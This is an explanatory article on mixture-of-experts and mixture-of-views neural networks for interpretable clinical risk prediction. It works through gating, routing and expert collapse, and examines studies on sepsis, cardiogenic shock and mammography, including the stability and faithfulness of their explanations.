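# Mixture-of-experts and mixture-of-views networks for interpretable clinical prediction

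## Clinical risk models and the mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts network is a prediction model built from several smaller models, called experts. Each expert gives an answer for the same case, and another component, the gate, sets how much each answer counts. The design dates from 1991, when its inventors tried it on speech sounds. Researchers have since applied it to medical data, in some cases as a mixture-of-views network, which gives each expert one source of data about the patient, such as one mammogram angle or the clinical notes. Part of the appeal is that a doctor or an auditor can see, at least in principle, which expert a risk estimate came from.

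### What a clinical risk model estimates

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns a probability. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur later. Clinicians use the probability to decide whether to refer a patient for tests, watch for deterioration or start a treatment. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures are well-known examples, and researchers publish thousands of new models every year.

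Many hospital studies use MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital and intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The mortality model in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) is typical. It uses age, gender, ethnic group, and diagnosis and procedure codes to estimate the probability of death in hospital. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* (2026) used the same database to identify heart failure and type 2 diabetes early in an admission and to predict readmission within 30 days.

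Researchers usually score these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, which means it ranked about 91 per cent of the 199,640 possible malignant-benign pairs correctly. For predicting death, *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.871 for a model made of many decision trees, 0.843 for a linear model and 0.730 for SOFA, a bedside score of organ failure.

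AUROC depends only on the order of the estimated risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put every woman below the 10 per cent risk at which guidance often favours advanced surgery. The journal version of their work, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), therefore recommends reporting AUROC with calibration (how well the estimated risks match observed frequencies) and a measure of clinical usefulness.

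### Why a clinician might want to look inside

A model can also rank patients well for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks performed best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the project still chose logistic regression because a rule-based system trained on one of its datasets had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. A model that relied on the pattern when deciding admissions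 could have sent high-risk patients home. Test patients from the same hospitals had received the same care, so the rule would have improved the model's AUROC.

Caruana and colleagues write that the neural network had certainly learned the asthma rule, but Caruana (2017), in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, says only that it probably had. The project's decision did not depend on this. Its researchers knew how to repair the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable, but the chance of similar patterns that nobody had noticed stopped them from using the network. Caruana's slides also list hierarchical mixtures of experts, which arrange several gates in a tree, among the methods that the project compared.

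An interpretable model can still harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue that this can happen even when a model keeps strong discrimination or calibration after deployment, because predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, doctors may withhold treatment from a patient with a poor forecast, and if the patient then dies, the forecast looks right.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

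The logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see it as a single negative coefficient and change it. Such a coefficient is a built-in explanation, meaning that a reader takes it directly from the parts of the model that compute the prediction. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model to 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up one curve for each factor (an input variable, such as age) and a few terms for pairs of factors. The asthma effect appeared again, as a term that someone editing the model could delete or redraw. The model's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are much harder to read.

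Collins and colleagues note that machine-learning models typically do not reduce to a simple equation, and that sometimes even the predictors they use are unclear. Researchers then rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction into a share for each factor by estimating how the output changes as factors are added. The type of model does not always determine whether developers present an equation or a post-hoc explanation. *A Systematic Review of Multivariate Models for Predicting Fall‐Related Injuries* (2026) lists one model that its developers published as a formula with a table of coefficients, and a logistic regression that its developers presented as a SHAP plot even though its coefficients were readable.

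A gate weight is a built-in explanation because the network multiplies it by an expert's output when computing the final risk. This does not establish whether the weight faithfully describes what the model used.

### The 1991 design

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). When a single network has to handle several kinds of case, adjusting it for one kind disturbs what it has learned about the others and slows training. With several small expert networks and a gate, an error on one case changes mainly the expert that handled it.

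For a patient with record x, the model gives outcome y the probability

p(y | x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | x)

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives to the outcome and gᵢ(x) is that expert's gate weight. The gate computes a score sᵢ for each expert from the record and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Because the scores depend on x, two patients can receive quite different weights, whereas an ordinary average of models uses the same weights for every patient.

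The gate and the experts train together, and the error measure used in training affects how much the experts depend on one another. Earlier systems compared the correct answer with the blend of all the experts' outputs. Jacobs and colleagues observed that each expert then has to cancel the error left by the others, which makes the experts interdependent and leads many of them to contribute to every case. They proposed treating the gate as if it picked one expert at random, and training the system to make the correct answer as probable as possible under that procedure. Each expert then has to produce a whole answer by itself.

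### A worked example

Suppose a mixture of two experts estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. Expert A outputs 0.8 and expert B outputs 0.3. The gate gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. An expert's contribution is its gate weight multiplied by its output, so A contributes 0.56 and B contributes 0.09. The model's estimate is the sum of these contributions, 0.65.

Once the pathology result is known, it is used to train each expert in proportion to that expert's share of responsibility for the case. *Mixtures-of-Experts*, a teaching handout by Jacobs (2008), uses Bayes' rule to derive this share as the expert's gate weight times the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the sum of these products for all experts. If the tumour is malignant, A's share is 0.56/0.65 = 0.86 and B's is 0.09/0.65 = 0.14. If it is benign, an outcome to which A and B gave probabilities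 of 0.2 and 0.7, the products are 0.14 and 0.21, and the shares are 0.40 and 0.60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of malignancy | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Share of the training signal if malignant | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Push on the gate if malignant | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Share of the training signal if benign | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Push on the gate if benign | −0.30 | +0.30 |

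Training changes each expert's gate score in proportion to the expert's share minus its present gate weight, which Jacobs shows is the exact gradient. After a malignant result, the gate shifts towards A for patients who resemble this one. Training also corrects each expert in proportion to its share times its error. B's error was much larger than A's (0.7 against 0.2), but with logistic experts the correction to B is only about 0.10, against about 0.17 for A, because A already handles this case and so has the larger share.

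Experts specialise through a feedback loop during training, without labels for the kinds of patient. If one expert is slightly better on one kind of patient early on, the gate gives it more weight for those patients. It then receives more of the training signal from them and improves further. The other expert receives little of that signal and gradually specialises in the cases where it does better.

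Jacobs and colleagues observed this in an experiment with recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. All the experts began with equal weights and moved towards the same compromise solution. Small differences in their errors then led some to specialise in one pair of similar vowels and others in the second pair. The mixtures classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed only about half as many passes through the data.

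The experts' specialities depend on the gate's inputs. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton trained similar networks on ten vowels. With only sound frequencies as input, the experts divided the cases roughly by tongue position. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, while the experts still received the sound frequencies, the experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. One expert took 84 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, and another took 87 per cent of the children and 29 per cent of the women. Experts in a clinical model are likely to overlap in the same way, so one that appears to specialise in elderly patients may well serve many others.

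### Soft routing, hard routing and expert collapse

The risk of 0.65 in the example comes from soft routing, which averages all the experts' predictions by gate weight. Hard routing uses only the expert with the largest weight, so it would give A's 0.8. This is simpler to explain because the output comes from one expert, but a small change in the weights can change the output sharply. If A's weight fell from 0.51 to 0.49, soft routing would lower the risk from 0.555 to 0.545, while hard routing would lower it from 0.8 to 0.3.

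Nowlan and Hinton found that after training the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1, so in practice combining experts can be close to choosing one. Peralta, Saavedra and colleagues (2019), in *Mixture of Experts with Entropic Regularization for Data Classification*, considered this tendency a handicap for complicated data and added a training term that spreads the weights out. Accuracy rose by roughly 1 to 4 per cent in most of their comparisons, though not on the datasets with the most variables. On some datasets the best setting of the term was negative, which concentrates the weights even more, so no single amount of sharing seems to suit every dataset.

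*Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes newer systems as often using hard routing or the related top-k routing, which keeps the few experts with the largest weights. Developers of large language models adopted mixtures of experts to save computation, not to explain decisions. The saving comes from running only a few experts for each piece of text.

The feedback that produces specialists can also cause expert collapse, in which the gate sends nearly all cases to a few experts and the rest get too little training signal to become useful. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes the danger as a gate that concentrates on a small number of experts too early. Something similar happened in the early vowel simulations by Jacobs and colleagues, where every run with four or eight experts ended with only two or three that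 had any real weight. Two or three were enough for that task, and Nowlan and Hinton credited the loss of surplus experts with part of their networks' good performance on new speakers. Collapse is more serious for someone who hopes to learn about a patient from the choice of expert, because that choice is uninformative if the same expert takes every patient.

The standard remedy is a load-balancing penalty. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) gives it as

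L = α N Σᵢ hᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, hᵢ the fraction of cases that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average gate weight of expert i, and α the strength of the penalty. With two experts, the penalty is 2α if one of them takes everything and α if they share the cases and the weight equally. The same paper warns that the penalty interferes with the main training objective and can limit the quality of the final model. It also complicates the reading of a gate weight, because some patients may then go to an expert partly to even out the load.

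### Two things to inspect

The gate weights show that the model relied mostly on expert A, and partly on B, for the risk of 0.65. They do not show which features of the scan or the blood tests led A to its estimate of 0.8. With the 1991 vowel experts, researchers could see how each one classified the data, because each could only draw a straight line between classes and the lines could be plotted on a chart. When the expert is a deep network reading a mammogram, the gate weight identifies the expert, but its internal workings are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network.

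## Experts that each serve a group of patients

In one type of interpretable mixture, every expert receives the whole patient record, and the gate divides the patients among the experts, so each expert serves a group of patients. To explain a prediction, the gate provides the patient's group, and the expert provides the factors that count for that group.

The design suits diseases whose risk factors differ between groups of patients. A single linear formula must give each factor the same weight for everyone, but a model with several experts can use a different short formula for each group. The explanation can come directly from the model only if both the gate and the experts are readable, and in several of the clinical versions neither is readable.

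### Readable experts and a gate that picks one

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) develops a general version for tables and time series. Each expert can be any readable model that gradient training can adjust. The paper mostly uses linear regressions and soft decision trees. A linear regression multiplies each factor by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. An ordinary decision tree sends a case left or right at each question, such as whether the patient is over 65. A soft tree gives each branch a probability instead, so training can improve the questions in small steps.

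The gate can be linear or neural. A linear gate scores each expert with a weighted sum of the inputs, so a reader can see why a case went to a particular expert. A neural gate can draw more complicated boundaries between the groups, but the reader sees only which formula applies and needs a post-hoc method to find out why.

Another version adds a pretrained deep network as a fallback. One gate sends each case either to this network or to the interpretable experts, and a second gate picks among the experts. Developers can control how many cases the network handles by penalizing the average weight the first gate gives it. In a hospital, predictions from the network would have no built-in explanation, and they would tend to be for the difficult cases, where a doctor may most want one.

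Ismail and colleagues use hard routing at prediction, so each prediction comes from a single expert. If the gate and experts are linear, the model is therefore a list of conditions and formulas, and the formula shown for a case is exactly the one that produced its prediction. The team reports accuracy close to that of deep networks on many of its 15 datasets, which include store sales, electricity use, climate records and a breast cancer benchmark.

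An exact explanation can still be long. The sales model had 20 experts and 30 factors, which gives linear experts 600 coefficients in total, not counting the gate. Accuracy kept improving up to 40 linear experts. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may be harder to read than a single formula, because the reader has to follow how the expert was chosen and then how that expert makes its prediction.

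### Training the experts and the gate

Training minimises a sum of five terms:

L = L_pred + β L_use + γ L_div + δ L_smooth + λ L_gate

The Greek letters set the strength of each term. The first term measures prediction error. For a case with record x and a numerical outcome y, it is

L_pred = −log Σᵢ gᵢ(x) exp(−(y − fᵢ(x))²/2) / √(2π)

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of expert i and gᵢ(x) its gate weight. This follows the 1991 design in comparing each expert with the outcome separately.

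The second term guards against expert collapse:

L_use = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−k Uᵢ) − exp(−k)

Here n is the number of experts, Uᵢ is the average gate weight of expert i over all cases, and k is a setting that the developer chooses. With two experts and k = 10, the term is 0.50 if one expert receives all the weight, 0.07 for an 80–20 split, 0.03 for 70–30 and 0.01 for an even split. It penalises an idle expert heavily but only slightly penalises moderate inequality. This is useful for medical data because there is no reason to expect a hospital's patients to form groups of equal size.

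The diversity term, L_div, rewards experts for giving different outputs on the same case. It also rewards each expert for keeping its own output steady when training adds random noise to the inputs.

The smoothness term, L_smooth, applies only to time-ordered data. It penalises changes in the gate weights from one time step to the next, which would discourage the gate from switching a monitored patient between groups every hour. With time-ordered data, the gate also receives each expert's most recent error as an input. A single record taken at admission has no earlier time step, so neither the smoothness term nor the error input can be used.

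The last term, L_gate, penalizes errors in the gate's own prediction of the outcome. The gate makes this prediction only during training, to improve its choice of expert.

Training has two stages. The first trains the experts and the gate together on all five loss terms. The second freezes the experts and trains only the gate, using only the prediction term. Because the experts no longer change, the gate can learn which one does best on each case.

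Ismail and colleagues tested these parts on the sales data by removing them one at a time. Removing the second stage raised the error by about 1 per cent with a linear gate and 13 per cent with a neural one. Both increases are smaller than the margins they report for the full models, so the benefit of this stage is uncertain. Removing the smoothness term raised the error more, by 14 per cent with the linear gate and 26 per cent with the neural one.

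### A learned rule for electricity demand

Ismail and colleagues print one complete model, which forecasts electricity demand with two linear experts and a linear gate. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three past readings, from the most recent to the oldest, and let e₁ and e₂ be the recent errors of the two experts. The gate computes two scores:

s₁ = −0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.90x₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

s₂ = −0.03x₁ + 0.11x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

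The forecast then follows an if-then rule:

- If s₁ > s₂, the forecast is −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃.
- Otherwise, the forecast is −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃.

Subtracting the second score from the first shows what decides the choice:

s₁ − s₂ = −0.02x₁ − 0.08x₂ + 0.82x₃ + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂

The oldest reading has by far the largest coefficient, so high demand at that point sends the case to expert 1.

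The error coefficients make the gate more likely to choose an expert as that expert's recent error grows, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The likely reason is that the two forecasting formulas are almost the same. If all three readings are 1, expert 1 forecasts 0.831 and expert 2 forecasts 0.819. With such similar formulas, the experts' errors would rise and fall together, so the separate coefficients for e₁ and e₂ would mean little.

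The rule describes the model completely and exactly, and anyone can check it by hand. But the model treats the rule's two groups of cases almost identically, so someone told only that a case belonged to group 1 would learn very little.

### Short formulas for hospital patients

In *Effective and Interpretable Outcome Prediction by Training Sparse Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Folino, Pontieri and Sabatino (2024) apply a similar method to a hospital's log of the steps in treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They use logistic regressions as experts, a linear gate and hard routing. They too train the experts and gate together, then train the gate alone with the experts fixed. Finally, they shorten the formulas by keeping only the factors with the largest weights, up to a limit that the user sets.

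Their published example has six experts with at most four factors each. Together the experts use 20 of the 86 available factors. The model estimates the probability that a patient will leave hospital with the most common discharge type, "Release A", so its formulas are not about who develops sepsis or dies of it. These are the weights of two of the experts, which the paper numbers from 0 to 5:

| Factor | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
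|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | −0.38 | |
| Heart rate meets the criterion for inflammation | −0.44 | |
| Temperature meets the criterion for inflammation | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| Average time since the previous event | −0.36 | |
| Test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | | +0.35 |
| Low urine output | | −0.37 |
| Hospital group O | | +0.36 |

An abnormal temperature lowers the probability of Release A for patients who go to expert 4 and raises it for those who go to expert 5. The coefficient for intravenous fluids also has opposite signs in two of the experts. A single logistic regression could not represent these reversals without terms for combinations of factors.

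The kind of patient each expert serves is harder to determine. Eight of the 20 factors identify groups within the hospital organisation, including three of expert 2's four. The example also gives the experts' weights but not the gate's, so a reader can see what matters for group 4 but not why a patient is assigned to it.

The short formulas in this example also predict poorly. The mixture that uses them had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for one logistic regression on all the factors. With up to six factors per expert, the mixture reached 0.72. Folino and colleagues did not retrain the model after removing factors, which may explain part of the drop in AUROC.

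*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, August 2026) combines shallow decision trees, linear support vector machines and quadratic discriminant analysis as experts under a linear gate. A linear support vector machine separates the classes with a straight boundary. Quadratic discriminant analysis models the average and spread of each class, which usually produces a curved boundary. The choice of expert is supposed to show which kind of boundary suits each region of the data.

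The only medical test was a benchmark of 569 breast tumours with ten measurements each. Trees were the leading expert for 52.5 per cent of cases, quadratic analysis for 47.4 per cent, and the support vector machine for almost none. Accuracy was 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for a mixture of trees alone and 0.94 for a random forest.

The types also vary in how easy they are to read. A tree of depth two contains at most three questions, while quadratic analysis of ten measurements needs 130 averages, variances and covariances for two classes. A doctor who is told that a tumour falls in the quadratic group learns something about the shape of a boundary, but would still need to know which measurements made the tumour look malignant.

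### Groups formed by neural experts

The larger clinical studies use neural networks as experts. These models can find groups of patients, but developers need another method to work out which factors matter in each group.

Li, Zhu and Levy proposed deep mixture neural networks in 2020 for patients with acute heart failure. As Srivastava and Rajan (2023) describe the design in *EXPERTNET*, a network encodes each patient's record in a compact form, and a softmax gate uses this encoding to divide the patients into groups. The model then averages the predictions of several expert networks, weighted by the gate's outputs. Srivastava and Rajan also cite a warning from Li, Zhu and Levy that the gate can put every patient in one group.

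Srivastava and Rajan saw this happen when they ran the method on intensive-care data. With three experts, it predicted acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, with an AUROC of 0.760, which was not significantly different from the 0.766 of their own model, ExpertNet. But on a measure of how well the groups were separated, which runs from −1 to 1, the older method scored 0.02 and ExpertNet scored 0.42. Srivastava and Rajan attribute the low scores to degenerate or empty groups. They were testing a competitor's method, which its inventors might have tuned better, but the result still shows that a mixture can predict about as well as a competing model without finding useful groups.

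ExpertNet tries to prevent this by building the groups more deliberately:

1. One network compresses each record into a short list of numbers, and a second network learns to reconstruct the record from that list.
2. A standard clustering method finds a centre for each group among the compressed records.
3. The patient's gate weight for group j is proportional to 1/(1 + dⱼ²), where dⱼ is the distance to the centre of that group. A patient at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another has weights of 0.71 and 0.29.
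4. All the parts then train together, with a penalty for uneven group sizes. Each expert learns from every patient, but more from those in its own group, so that an expert with a small group still has enough data.
5. Finally, the compression network stays fixed while the experts train further.

The finished model uses soft routing. It uses data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to estimate the risk of a complication later in the stay. The sepsis data covered 30,661 patients, of whom 1,844 developed sepsis, and the lung-failure data covered 22,450, with 1,701 cases. AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.86 for sepsis and from 0.77 to 0.79 for lung failure, depending on the number of groups.

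To find which factors matter in each group, Srivastava and Rajan trained random forests to imitate the experts and ranked the factors the forests used. This post-hoc explanation describes the forests directly, but the experts only as well as the forests imitate them. For sepsis, the rankings differed little between groups. Seven of the ten leading factors were the same in all three: temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, white blood cell count, age, glucose and the time between hospital admission and intensive care.

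The lists differed more for lung failure, where only heart rate appeared in all three. In the group with the most patients on ventilators, the leading factors included several parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Srivastava and Rajan suggest that doctors closely monitor this score in patients who spend a long time on a ventilator. The score may also partly reflect the ventilation itself, since a patient with a breathing tube cannot speak and so scores low on the verbal part.

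Researchers can also use patient groups to compare treatments. *Clinical Phenotyping with an Outcomes-driven Mixture of Experts* (Hurley, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 28,304 patients in United States registries who had a heart attack with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. Doctors may support these patients with a balloon pump in the aorta or a small pump in the left ventricle. To compare the two devices fairly, researchers need to match patients who were alike before treatment.

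Their gate therefore sees only 12 facts known before treatment, such as age, first blood pressure and which arteries have narrowed. The experts also receive 15 facts about treatment and its course, and the model averages their estimates of the risk of death in hospital. Training on deaths pushes the gate towards divisions that matter for survival, and the finished gate can still place a new patient before treatment starts. The model had an AUROC of about 0.85 and produced five groups:

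| Group | Patients | Mean age | Deaths, all patients | Deaths, balloon pump only | Deaths, ventricular pump only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21,728 | 68 | 30.3% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| B | 2,809 | 55 | 14.6% | 14.5% | 29.6% |
| C | 2,053 | 56 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
| D | 1,639 | 52 | 7.3% | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| E | 75 | 46 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 0% (one patient) |

In each of the four larger groups, mortality was 15 or 16 percentage points higher among patients with the ventricular pump. Overall risk differed greatly between the groups, so the relative difference between devices was larger in the low-risk groups. These results do not show that the pump causes deaths, because the registries lacked information on the severity of shock, which affects both the choice of device and survival. Hurley and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses for future trials.

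### Patients near the border between groups

Under hard routing, a small shift in the gate weights can change both the prediction and the reasons for it. A patient with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 gets one formula, while a patient with an almost identical record might have weights of 0.49 and 0.51 and get the other. Each explanation would be faithful to what the model used for that patient, but a doctor who saw both patients would get different reasons for what looks like the same case.

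The sepsis experts in the first table show how much the reasons could differ. If a patient with an abnormal temperature moved just across the border from expert 4 to expert 5, the temperature would count for Release A instead of against it. Weighting the two coefficients by 0.51 and 0.49 gives about +0.06, which suggests that temperature matters little for patients near this border. This estimate is rough because soft routing averages probabilities, not coefficients, but a reader could not infer it from either expert's formula alone.

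The size of the jump in the prediction depends on how much the experts' predictions differ at the border. In the electricity rule, the two forecasts differ by 0.032x₁ − 0.06x₂ + 0.04x₃, which is 0.012 when all the readings are 1, so crossing the border there changes the formula but hardly affects the forecast. Where the experts differ more, crossing the border also changes the forecast more. The designer therefore faces a tradeoff, because differences between experts make group membership informative but also make the prediction change abruptly at the border.

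The training terms of Ismail and colleagues do not solve the problem. The smoothness term compares one series with itself at successive times, so it does not limit the jump between two similar patients. The diversity term pushes the experts' outputs apart and could make that jump larger.

Soft routing removes the jump, but no single expert's formula explains the result. Chatterjee and colleagues average their experts' predictions and label each case with the expert that has the largest weight. If two experts have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the label leaves out the second even though it contributes almost as much as the first. A developer could show both formulas with their weights, which would be more accurate, but the doctor would have to reconcile them.

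In their study of cardiogenic shock, Hurley and colleagues found that many gate weights were very close to 0 or 1, so many patients were far from any border. The model's AUROC was higher for patients whose gate weights were more balanced between groups. This is encouraging for soft routing, which their model uses, but it does not show how well a single expert would have done for the same patients, or whether two similar patients would have received similar explanations.

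### Whether a group matches a clinical category

A gate forms groups that help the model to predict, and these need not be groups that a doctor would recognise. Srivastava and Rajan call the ExpertNet groups clinically meaningful because many measurements differ between them. Their own table of averages suggests another reading for sepsis:

| Sepsis group | Patients in the training data | Developed sepsis | Mean blood pH | Mean carbon dioxide pressure in the blood |
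|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,511 | 9.3% | 7.37 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 4,978 | 6.7% | 4.15 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 9,662 | 3.0% | 0.14 | 0.0 |

Normal blood pH is about 7.4, and nobody could survive at the average pH of group 2 or group 3. The data probably contain a zero wherever the hospital did not measure pH. If so, nearly everyone in group 1 had a blood-gas test, compared with a little over half of group 2 and about 2 per cent of group 3. The groups would then largely reflect which patients had the test.

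That information can be useful for prediction, because doctors tend to order blood gases for patients who worry them, and group 3 had the lowest rate of sepsis. But it is misleading as an explanation, because "This patient belongs to the low-risk group" would partly mean that no doctor had ordered the test. The model could also go wrong in a hospital that tests everyone. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data similarly came from what doctors did rather than from the disease. Testing probably doesn't fully explain the groups, though, since group 2 also differs clinically, with an average blood pressure well below that of the other two.

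In their study of cardiogenic shock, Hurley and colleagues observe that training on deaths strongly drew the patients who died into one group. Group A holds 77 per cent of all patients and has about twice the death rate of the next group. Telling a doctor that a patient's risk is high because the patient belongs to group A therefore comes close to repeating the risk estimate. The 75 patients in group E did not fit any description, and Hurley and colleagues treat them as possible outliers.

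Chatterjee and colleagues point out that expert collapse, where one expert takes nearly every case, can be the right result because the data may not contain several groups. They have no test for telling this apart from a failure of training. When one expert took more than 90 per cent of cases, they also trained that expert alone and reported either its accuracy or the mixture's, whichever was higher. This makes it harder to judge the mixture itself.

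### Whether the groups survive retraining

Hospitals retrain models as new data arrive. If the groups change each time, an explanation based on group membership reflects the training run more than the patient. Group numbers also have no fixed meaning, since the patients assigned to expert 1 in one run may be assigned to expert 3 in the next.

Hurley and colleagues measured this directly by training their model on different portions of the data and comparing the resulting groups with the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of patients belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings, however the groups are numbered, and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

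The five-group model scored 0.43, which Hurley and colleagues describe as high stability. That is clearly better than chance, but many patients could still change groups. The researchers call a three-group version similarly stable, although its score in their table is only 0.20.

Prediction accuracy gave almost no warning of the difference. The strength of the penalty that encourages even use of the experts had a large effect on the stability of the groups and very little on AUROC, as these results for models with five experts show:

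| Penalty | Agreement between groupings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.840 |
| 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.849 |
| 0.010 (chosen) | 0.43 | 0.851 |
| 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.849 |

Hurley and colleagues chose five experts, largely because that number gave the most stable groups, and then chose the penalty by AUROC. Compared with a penalty of 0.006, their choice raised AUROC by 0.002, which is within the margin of error, and reduced the agreement between groupings from 0.60 to 0.43. The penalty of 0.006 would have been better for a model meant to explain risk through groups.

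The other designs provide less evidence on this point. Srivastava and Rajan repeated their experiments on 21 random splits of the data and reported how well separated the groups were in each run, but two runs can produce equally well-separated groups with different members. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the training data but used the same random starting point throughout, so they did not test whether a different start would give different experts. They acknowledge that readable experts and visible gate weights do not establish that an explanation is useful, faithful or stable.

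## Experts that each read one view of the patient

A mixture of views divides each patient's data among the experts instead of dividing the patients into groups. Each expert receives one view, meaning one source or representation of the data, such as the laboratory values. It receives the same view in every training run, so its role is fixed. In the sepsis and cardiogenic shock models, by contrast, researchers had to work out after training what the patients in each group had in common, and retraining could change the answer.

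### The mixture-of-views network

Shachor, Greenspan and Goldberger (2018) developed the design for mammograms in *A Mixture of Views Network*. A screening examination usually includes two X-ray images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a 45-degree angle (the mediolateral oblique view). An abnormality can be clear in one image and hard to see in the other, and which image is clearer varies from woman to woman.

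Earlier systems combined the images in simpler ways. Some classified each image separately and averaged the results, so cancer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would give 0.55, regardless of which image was clearer. Others joined the measurements from both images into one long list for a single network. Such a network can use any combination of measurements, but its output can't be separated into a contribution from each image.

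A mixture of views keeps a separate expert for each image and replaces the fixed average with a gate:

p(y | x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | xⁱ)

Here x stands for all the patient's data and xⁱ for the part that comes from view i. The only change from the 1991 equation is that expert i receives xⁱ instead of x, while the gate still receives x. If the gate gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to the experts in the example, their contributions are 0.72 and 0.04, and the estimate is 0.76 instead of 0.55.

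Because each expert reads only one image, if the expert for the image from above outputs 0.9, nothing in the other image can have affected that number. The gate, however, computes the weight of 0.8 from both images, so each image can also affect the risk through the gate.

### Keeping each expert competent alone

Under the 1991 training method, an expert that performs badly at the start gets little weight and so learns little. Its output may then poorly reflect what its image shows. Shachor and colleagues first tried training each expert separately to initialize the whole network, but the benefit disappeared after a few rounds of joint training.

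They therefore added a second term to the quantity that training maximises:

Σₜ log p(yₜ | xₜ) + λ Σᵢ Σₜ log pᵢ(yₜ | xₜⁱ)

The index t runs over the training cases. The first term measures how well the whole mixture predicts the outcomes. The second measures how well each expert predicts them by itself, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

In the gradient, the second term adds λ to the weight with which an expert learns from each case, which would otherwise equal the expert's share of responsibility. In the earlier example of a malignant tumour, the shares were 0.86 and 0.14, so expert A's learning weight was about six times expert B's. With λ = 1, the value that worked best for Shachor and colleagues, the weights would be 1.86 and 1.14, a ratio of about 1.6.

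The extra term also makes the model easier to interpret, because each expert's output becomes a meaningful estimate of the risk from one view. A doctor can compare the two estimates to see whether the images indicate different levels of risk.

### The mammography experiment

Shachor and colleagues tested the network on microcalcifications, small deposits of calcium in the breast that are sometimes a sign of cancer. Their data came from a public mammography database and covered 705 clusters of deposits, each with an image from both angles. Biopsies had shown 372 clusters to be benign and 333 malignant. For each image, the network received 14 texture features, such as the entropy and skewness of the pattern around the cluster, rather than the image itself.

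The team trained separate models for dense and fatty breast tissue and used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the others. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Dense tissue | Fatty tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Image from above only | 0.639 | 0.695 |
| Oblique image only | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| Average of the two outputs | 0.641 | 0.699 |
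| One network on the joined features | 0.637 | 0.704 |
| Mixture of views | 0.661 | 0.708 |

In dense tissue, the mixture was significantly better than each of the other methods. Averaging barely improved on using the image from above alone, so almost all the benefit of a second image depended on the gate. In fatty tissue, none of the differences was significant, which Shachor and colleagues attributed to having half as much data. The best of these models separated benign from malignant clusters only moderately well.

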